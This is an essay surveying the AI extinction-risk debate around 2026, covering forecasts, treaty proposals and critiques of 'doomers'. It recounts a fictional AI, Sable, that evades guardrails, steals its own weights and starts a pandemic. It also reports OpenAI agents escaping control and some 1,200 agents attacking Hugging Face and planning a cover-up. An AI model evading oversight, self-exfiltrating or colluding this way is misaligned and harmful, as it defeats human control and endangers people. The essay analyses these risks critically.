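In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up AI research. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The same analysis gives a multiple of 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found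 most informative, so readers can't check much of the reasoning.

A doubling in the speed of AI progress could be the start of an explosion or a one-time change to a faster, steady pace. Suppose that a new generation of models takes 12 months to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total is 12 + 6 + 3 + … months, so any number of generations would fit into two years. If every later generation takes six months instead, progress is twice as fast as before but steady. METR's figure fits either pattern, and it would take several more such measurements to tell them apart.

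Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, now thinks the explosion could come very soon. In an interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers race ahead without precautions. He pointed to METR's finding and to hundreds of mathematical results that AI had produced in about a month. He was speaking as a private citizen, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

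*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016, except for the timing. In 2022 he said that self-improvement would look like AI doing ordinary research and development, which is what METR tried to measure. He also remains far from Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster. If a takeover requires superintelligence, his figures for full-speed development imply a chance of at least 0.10 ÷ 0.33, or about 30%, that a superintelligence built within the year would take over. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, summarises his view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can.

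The disagreement about learning from failure has weakened most, because trial and error takes time and a year allows few rounds of it. Christiano now thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and he hopes that AIs will find the solution during the intelligence explosion. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve alignment would itself be too dangerous to trust, and that humans can't tell good proposals from bad ones. In 2022 Christiano had answered that checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field. That is certainly true of mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, but less clearly true of a proposal for controlling a superintelligence, because the decisive check would be to build one.

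Other forecasters expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. The two agreed that even 20% was enough to require a serious plan. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, but says he has seen no plan that would make it likely to go well if it arrives then.

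### Whether a superintelligence would win

A superintelligence would still have to defeat humanity. In "AGI Ruin" Yudkowsky imagined one that emails DNA sequences to a laboratory, persuades someone to mix the resulting proteins, and so builds microscopic machines that kill everyone at the same moment. The book spends three chapters on a slower story about an AI called Sable. Sable evades its guardrails, steals a copy of its own weights and runs that copy where nobody is watching. It then gets access to biology laboratories, starts a pandemic and improves itself into a true superintelligence. Eventually it covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels.

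Kraus thinks the obstacles in the story show how people could stop a real AI like Sable. In the story, Sable begins to think in a language its makers can't interpret, which more careful researchers would treat as a warning. Better security at AI companies and laboratories would make both the theft and the pandemic harder. Cheap AI monitors could read everything an advanced model writes. Kraus also doubts that a moderately superhuman AI could quickly invent self-replicating factories, and notes that billions of other capable AI agents might stand in its way.

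He objects most to how passive the humans in the story are. Sable's makers do no real safety testing, the world has no meaningful AI regulation, and nobody suspects an AI of starting a plague that lasts for years. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that their story is only an illustration, and that a superintelligence would find a route nobody had thought to block. That reply is partly persuasive, but it makes the claim very hard to test.

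In the story, Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. AI proved it in November 2026, and no AI has taken over the world. That settles little, because the takeover also depends on Sable having goals of its own, time without supervision, and skill at hacking, biology and manipulating people, none of which a proof requires. The surrounding events are more informative and partly support Kraus, who found the world's passivity in the story implausible. By the time of the proof, outside evaluators had worked inside Anthropic and the danger was a political issue. But for some weeks there was something close to that passivity. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien date the first escapes by OpenAI's agents to May, and OpenAI said little publicly about the escapes until the end of July.

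### From one try to a halt

If failure on the first critical try kills everyone, the obvious precaution is to wait until someone knows how to succeed. But one company can't make the others wait. "AGI Ruin" supposes that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Even if each of the six independently had a 90% chance of getting alignment right, the chance that all six would is 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

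In 2022 Yudkowsky did not think a halt was achievable. He wrote that the first developer would have to use its AI for a "pivotal act" that stopped everyone else. To show the scale required, he gave the example of burning all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, though he did not recommend it. Christiano disliked the whole idea. He wrote that states would correctly see a company with that much power as a threat to their existence, and that ordinary policy was more likely to work than Yudkowsky thought humanity was to survive.

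In a TIME article of 29 March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI was not enough. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had called for that pause in an open letter. Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and a limit on computing power that would fall as algorithms improved. He wrote that countries should track every GPU sold and be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also said that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of such an exchange to stop large training runs.

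Many readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes or for violence against AI researchers. Yudkowsky later clarified that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons first, and that violence by individuals would be wrong and achieve nothing. He meant that states should enforce a treaty as they enforce other laws, with force that offenders can foresee and avoid, and he thought it more honest to say so openly. His clarification answers the charge of inciting terrorism, but his policy still includes bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centre if that country refuses to stop. That makes sense only to someone nearly sure that the data centre would otherwise kill everyone.

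MIRI reorganised itself around the same conclusion. In January 2024 it announced that alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time, and that it would put policy and public communication first. Its new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In November 2025 its technical governance team published a draft, to be led by the United States and China, with these main terms:

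| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ calculations | banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ calculations | allowed under monitoring |
| Owning chips equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100s | must be registered and kept in a monitored facility |
| Research that advances AI towards superintelligence | banned |

Outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twenty times as much computation as the limit allows. The limit on chips is so low because small groups could otherwise train AI in secret. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, but in practice training uses perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, sixteen H100s would need about 18 days to perform 10²² calculations and about five years to perform 10²⁴. The hardware rules look enforceable in principle, because few companies can make advanced chips and large data centres are hard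 to hide. The research ban would be much harder to enforce, because a better algorithm can fit on a memory stick and reduces the number of chips needed to build a dangerous AI.

### Whether anyone should stop alone

Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, reject a halt. People who support one disagree about what to do until governments agree to it. In the autumn of 2026 Scott Alexander coined the term SURA, "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", for a position he opposes. According to *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its supporters say that companies and countries that take alignment seriously must stop even if their rivals carry on, and that employees who take it seriously should quit. Alexander also wants a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. He argues that without one, much of humanity's chance of survival depends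 on people inside the leading companies who care about alignment, and that SURA would remove them.

Mowshowitz calls this Alexander's strongest point but disputes how much it proves about any single person or company. He thinks resignations alert people to the danger, and that reasonable versions of SURA would probably help even if the race goes on. He also thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

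Much of this dispute depends on how likely alignment is to succeed during a race. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a global pause gives a 90% chance of survival, and that the chance of getting a pause rises from 10% to 15% if the careful people stop alone. Someone who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of surviving a race with careful people in it, and a 30% chance without them, should want them to stay, because their leaving cuts the overall chance of survival from 54% to 39%. Someone who puts those two chances at 5% and 3% should want them to leave, because that raises the overall chance from about 14% to 16%. Alexander and Yudkowsky could therefore give employees opposite advice even if they agreed entirely about politics.

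Christiano wants a more limited stop, in which developers cease improving their training algorithms now and resume once their security can prevent theft, which he thinks could take six to twelve months. Constantin quotes him as saying that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He argues that if the companies race first and slow down later, an adversary could steal their models or methods and continue development on its own. He admits that few people share this view.

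Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, he proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let governments block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. There is already some evidence that outside evaluators would be useful. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

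Amodei's plan differs from MIRI's mainly in what it assumes about testing. A wait of 60 to 90 days is useful if the faults testers find in one model resemble those of its successor, and Christiano argued in 2022 that they would. If the successor differs sharply, testers could do everything right and still learn little about it.

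## How the word "doomer" is used and why critics distrust the people it names

In the 2000s, people on internet forums about peak oil, the point after which world oil production can only fall, used "doomer" for someone who expected the shortage to bring down civilisation. Some called themselves doomers. Paul Chefurka, a Canadian doomer with his own website, advised readers to adapt their homes and to think about not having children. In September 2018, users of the message board 4chan turned the doomer into a cartoon character, a man in his twenties who had stopped trying, drawn with a dark beanie and a cigarette. The character's name was a play on "boomer". Journalists then applied the word to people who thought it was too late to prevent climate catastrophe, and by 2023 it was a common word for pessimists about AI.

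These older uses suggest someone who has given up. Most people now called AI doomers have not, and their views differ. Some think extinction is plausible enough to act on without thinking it likely. Evan Hubinger, for example, puts the chance at "over 10%". Even a lower estimate can be reason enough to want precautions, since a 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an expected 400 million deaths. Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is probable, and nearly certain if anyone builds a superintelligence. Fatalists think nobody can prevent it, but they are hard to find among prominent doomers. Even Yudkowsky, whose "death with dignity" post came close to fatalism, demands a worldwide halt.

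*Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) defines AI doomers as people who argue that we face a high risk of extinction from AI, which could cover both Hubinger and Yudkowsky. A shared label makes it easy to think, wrongly, that a critic who shows that a 99.5% estimate is absurd has also refuted a 10% estimate.

People who work on AI safety have argued about whether to use the word "doomer". One objector had assumed it meant someone with a p(doom) above about 80%, but heard several other definitions after asking around at a party. The main complaint was that the label turns a belief into a tribal identity, which is harder to give up when the evidence changes, and that a label for one tribe soon produces an opposing one. Outsiders also chose the word, often to mock the people it names.

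Defenders of the label answer that it names a real cluster of views, associated with MIRI, and that nobody has offered a better name. Staff at some Berkeley organisations that fund or carry out safety research use "doomer" without hostility. "AI pessimist" is too broad, because people can be pessimistic about AI for reasons that don't require a superintelligence. An article in Salon (2026), for example, called pessimism about AI warranted because of data centres, mass surveillance and war crimes.

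The doomers' older name, "AI safety", had also become too broad. Yudkowsky complained that it now meant "short-term publishable, fundable, 'relatable' topics affiliated with academic-left handwringing". He campaigned instead for "AI notkilleveryoneism", a slogan for work aimed only at preventing extinction. That name could not be applied to work on a chatbot's manners, but it is clumsy to say and never spread widely.

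Others call themselves "doomers". In *The Education of a Doomer*, Borretti (2026) explains how he went from optimism about AI to extreme concern. He had expected alignment to be a normal engineering problem, partly because early language models seemed so human. He changed his mind as companies came to rely on reinforcement learning, which he says produces agents that "work exactly like Yudkowsky says". He also expects people to hand power to AIs willingly, because the AIs will seem wiser. That future need not involve extinction, so he uses the word more loosely than Ough does.

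### Distraction from present harms

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models. Four of the paper's authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected within days. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they attributed the harm to what people and corporations do with automated systems now. They asked regulators for transparency, accountability and protection for exploited workers. Mitchell told reporters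 that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres extended the criticism in a 2024 paper to what they call the TESCREAL bundle: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements overlap in membership and funding, and several look forward to enhanced or digital successors to humanity spreading through space. Gebru and Torres trace them to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that they drive the pursuit of superintelligence. On this account, doomers and accelerationists want much the same future and disagree mainly about the risk of getting there.

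Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* distinguishes "terminal" extinction, in which our species dies out, from "final" extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. The article argues that Yudkowsky and Soares care only about final extinction. It quotes Yudkowsky telling Stephen Wolfram that being replaced by a better organism doesn't worry him, which is some evidence for the claim. This should matter to anyone choosing allies, because a person who wants humans to continue as they are might support a halt to AI development now and oppose Yudkowsky later. But his view doesn't make a misaligned superintelligence any safer. A reviewer in Arc rejects the pair's transhumanism outright but still thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss them.

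Natasha Lennard revived the distraction charge on 14 September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argues that talk of extinction is convenient for the executives whatever they believe, and that it came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms.

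*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on whether such talk reduces concern about present harms, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about catastrophic risk, present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which participants thought more likely than catastrophe throughout. In one experiment, the catastrophe headlines lowered ratings of how serious present harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a possible sign of distraction, but a larger experiment did not replicate the result.

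These results are evidence against the claim that extinction talk distracts individual readers. They are weaker evidence about legislators, editors or funders, who have limited time and money to divide, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reviews the supposed effects of extinction talk, including greater hype and investment, and suggests that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. But it grants that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could well draw attention away from current harms. Lennard's own examples weaken her argument, because opposition to data centres and classroom AI grew while extinction was already in the news.

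On the day Lennard's article appeared, David Futrelle published a reply from the left to views like hers. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) argues that people should be afraid and should regulate aggressively. His main evidence is an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents planned the attack and an attempted cover-up on message boards they had built for themselves. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Margaret Mitchell worked at Hugging Face when she criticised the pause letter in 2023. An AI that evades control can now do harm in the present, so it is harder to argue that people must choose between addressing present and future dangers.

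### Progress and state control

Accelerationists complain that doomers would stop technology that people need. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made this case in two 2023 essays. In "Why AI Will Save the World" he called the fear of killer AI a category error, arguing that AI is mathematics and code that people build and own, not a living thing with motives. He compared AI's opponents to the "Baptists and bootleggers" behind Prohibition, meaning sincere reformers and the people who quietly profit from the reform. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" he wrote that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, which he called "a form of murder".

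The online movement e/acc, short for effective accelerationism, had been saying similar things since 2022. Its name is a mocking reference to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and has funded much AI safety work. Followers of e/acc call their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists, and use the word for anyone from a supporter of safety tests to Yudkowsky.

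Andreessen is right that delaying AI could lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean six million more deaths, or 0.075% of everyone alive. By this rough calculation, a one-year halt would save lives on balance if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points, and a thirty-year halt would have to cut it by more than 2.25 points. Someone with Hubinger's estimate could easily accept either halt, provided it worked. Andreessen thinks there is almost no risk to reduce, so in his view even a short halt would only do harm.

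His fear of state control is harder to answer. MIRI's draft treaty would make owners register quite small clusters of chips and would ban a whole field of research. Doomers can reply that governments already restrict nuclear material, and that Yudkowsky wants no exemption for governments or armies. But as algorithms improve, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller users. A government could abuse those powers even if all the treaty's supporters meant well.

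### Company hype and rules that shut out rivals

Critics also accuse AI companies of spreading fear to sell their products, since a machine capable of ending the world should also be capable of doing office work. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* said "The paranoia is the marketing" and cited OpenAI head Sam Altman's description of superintelligence as perhaps the most important and scary project in history. An earlier article in The Nation noted that Altman threatened to leave the European Union over its AI rules while proposing his own rules, which would have favoured companies rich enough to pay for safety work.

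In September 2026 the charge came mostly from the right. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, suggested that Jacob Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). He told an interviewer that the fear was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also asked why companies that want to slow down need the government's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). They don't need it, but a company that slows down alone leaves its rivals free to continue. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, called the reaction to Coxon a "psy op" and within days joined the call for a slowdown.

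The best evidence for a self-interested campaign is financial. Parker Thayer, a researcher whom Ough quotes, found that accounts belonging to AI doomers had spread Coxon's posts within minutes. He traced some of the doomers' funding to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune from Skype. Both have invested in Anthropic. They would say they did so to steer a more careful company, but they still stand to gain if it does well.

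Scott Alexander gives three replies in his essay on the supposed corporate plot. First, experts outside the companies are just as worried. He notes that the researchers in the AI Impacts survey were mostly academics without company ties, and that Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in equity so that he could criticise OpenAI freely after leaving. Yann LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Second, Alexander shows that the executives' fears are older than their companies. In October 2013, when Dario Amodei did not work in technology, he discussed the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in a conversation whose record runs to 62 pages. Third, Alexander says such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". The fall in AI shares in September and Bernie Sanders's proposal that month to ban the product support him.

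Alexander's evidence makes a deliberate hoax very unlikely. It does less to answer Stoller's worry, in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026), that the people building AI will decide how the public governs them, because a sincere executive can still propose rules that suit his company. Amodei's plan for outside testing and short waits would burden a small competitor proportionally more than Anthropic. MIRI's plan would stop every leading company from competing to build more advanced AI, so regulatory capture is a poor explanation of what Yudkowsky and Soares want.

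Opponents of regulation have financial backing too. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 posts on X and sorted them into nine lines of attack, including "doomer cult" and attempts to tie AI safety to the "woke left". Each rose sharply after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had links to the White House, Andreessen's firm or political groups that the industry supports. Johnston advocates stronger oversight of AI. He chose the accounts because they were pushing these attacks, so his data can show that industry figures joined in heavily, but not what share of the backlash they produced or whether anyone coordinated it. He also found prominent critics with no known ties to the industry, and he concedes that AI safety groups are well funded too.

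### A religion or a cult

Critics who accept that the doomers are sincere often compare them to believers in an apocalypse. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that *The Washington Post* quoted some in 2023 who said the claims "sound closer to a religion than research". According to an essay from the Social Science Research Council, an apocalyptic prophecy begins with people who are unhappy with a corrupt world. A prophet then warns of a coming cataclysm, and a time of suffering leaves only the worthy before a final crisis. AI doom likewise has a founder and a warning, and many doomers believe that an aligned superintelligence could bring something like paradise.

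Yudkowsky's view only partly matches millenarianism. Millenarian movements usually promise that the faithful will survive, whereas he expects a misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone, including the people who predicted it. He also wants people to prevent the event, not to prepare their souls for it. And a true warning can resemble a prophecy. The essay itself uses an approaching asteroid as its example of the final crisis, and astronomers could track an asteroid.

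Reviewers made similar comparisons when *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. Stephen Marche wrote in *The New York Times* that it read like a Scientology manual. In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, Watkins (2025) accused Yudkowsky of confusing an ordinary human obsession with death and a modern fear of a "techno-deity". The book still reached the *Times* bestseller list, and *The Guardian* recommended it to anyone who cares about the future. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus placed the truth somewhere between the Scientology comparison and the physicist Max Tegmark's verdict, "the most important book of the decade".

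Some of the most useful criticism came from people who take the danger seriously. Transformer's *Book Review* found the prose smug and said the authors never properly explain why an AI with different goals would exterminate us, given that humans haven't wiped out monkeys. A reader replied that human activity has endangered more than half of all primate species. Clara Collier, in *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism, thought the book less coherent than the authors' earlier work and accused them of failing to update their views. That complaint is more damaging than the cult comparison because readers can check it, for instance by asking what Yudkowsky changed after language models turned out so different from the AI he had expected.

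### Whether the warnings helped to start the race

Yudkowsky's warnings may also have encouraged people to build what he fears. According to Transformer, Greg Brockman read him avidly before co-founding OpenAI, and Amodei was an early follower of the movement Yudkowsky helped create. Yudkowsky also introduced DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg to Peter Thiel, who became their first major backer. Altman has said Yudkowsky did "more to accelerate AGI than anyone else".

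Altman's remark is partly a taunt, and nobody can know whether DeepMind would have found its money elsewhere. Still, the introduction to Thiel contributed directly, and the claim that AI will be powerful enough to end the world could plausibly attract ambitious people to the field. If so, doomers have a practical problem that better arguments won't solve, because more convincing warnings would also draw more people into building AI.

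### What a finding about motive can show

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says that the only question that matters about the book is whether its central claim is correct. None of the charges above answers that question. If extinction talk did distract from present harms or speed up the race, that would be a reason to talk about extinction differently, but it would not make the danger any smaller. If someone proved that Amodei would have issued the same warning whether or not AI was dangerous, his warning would be worthless as evidence. A reader who had raised their p(doom) because of it should then return to their earlier estimate, but would have no reason to go below it.

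Motives matter most when outsiders have to take someone's word for a claim. AI companies know far more than anyone else about what their unreleased models can do, so their financial interests are a good reason to demand outside inspection. The same caution applies to Andreessen and LeCun, who have money in AI and say there is little to fear. But readers don't need to trust Yudkowsky to judge whether an AI with a badly chosen goal would have a reason to resist a shutdown, because they can work through the argument themselves.
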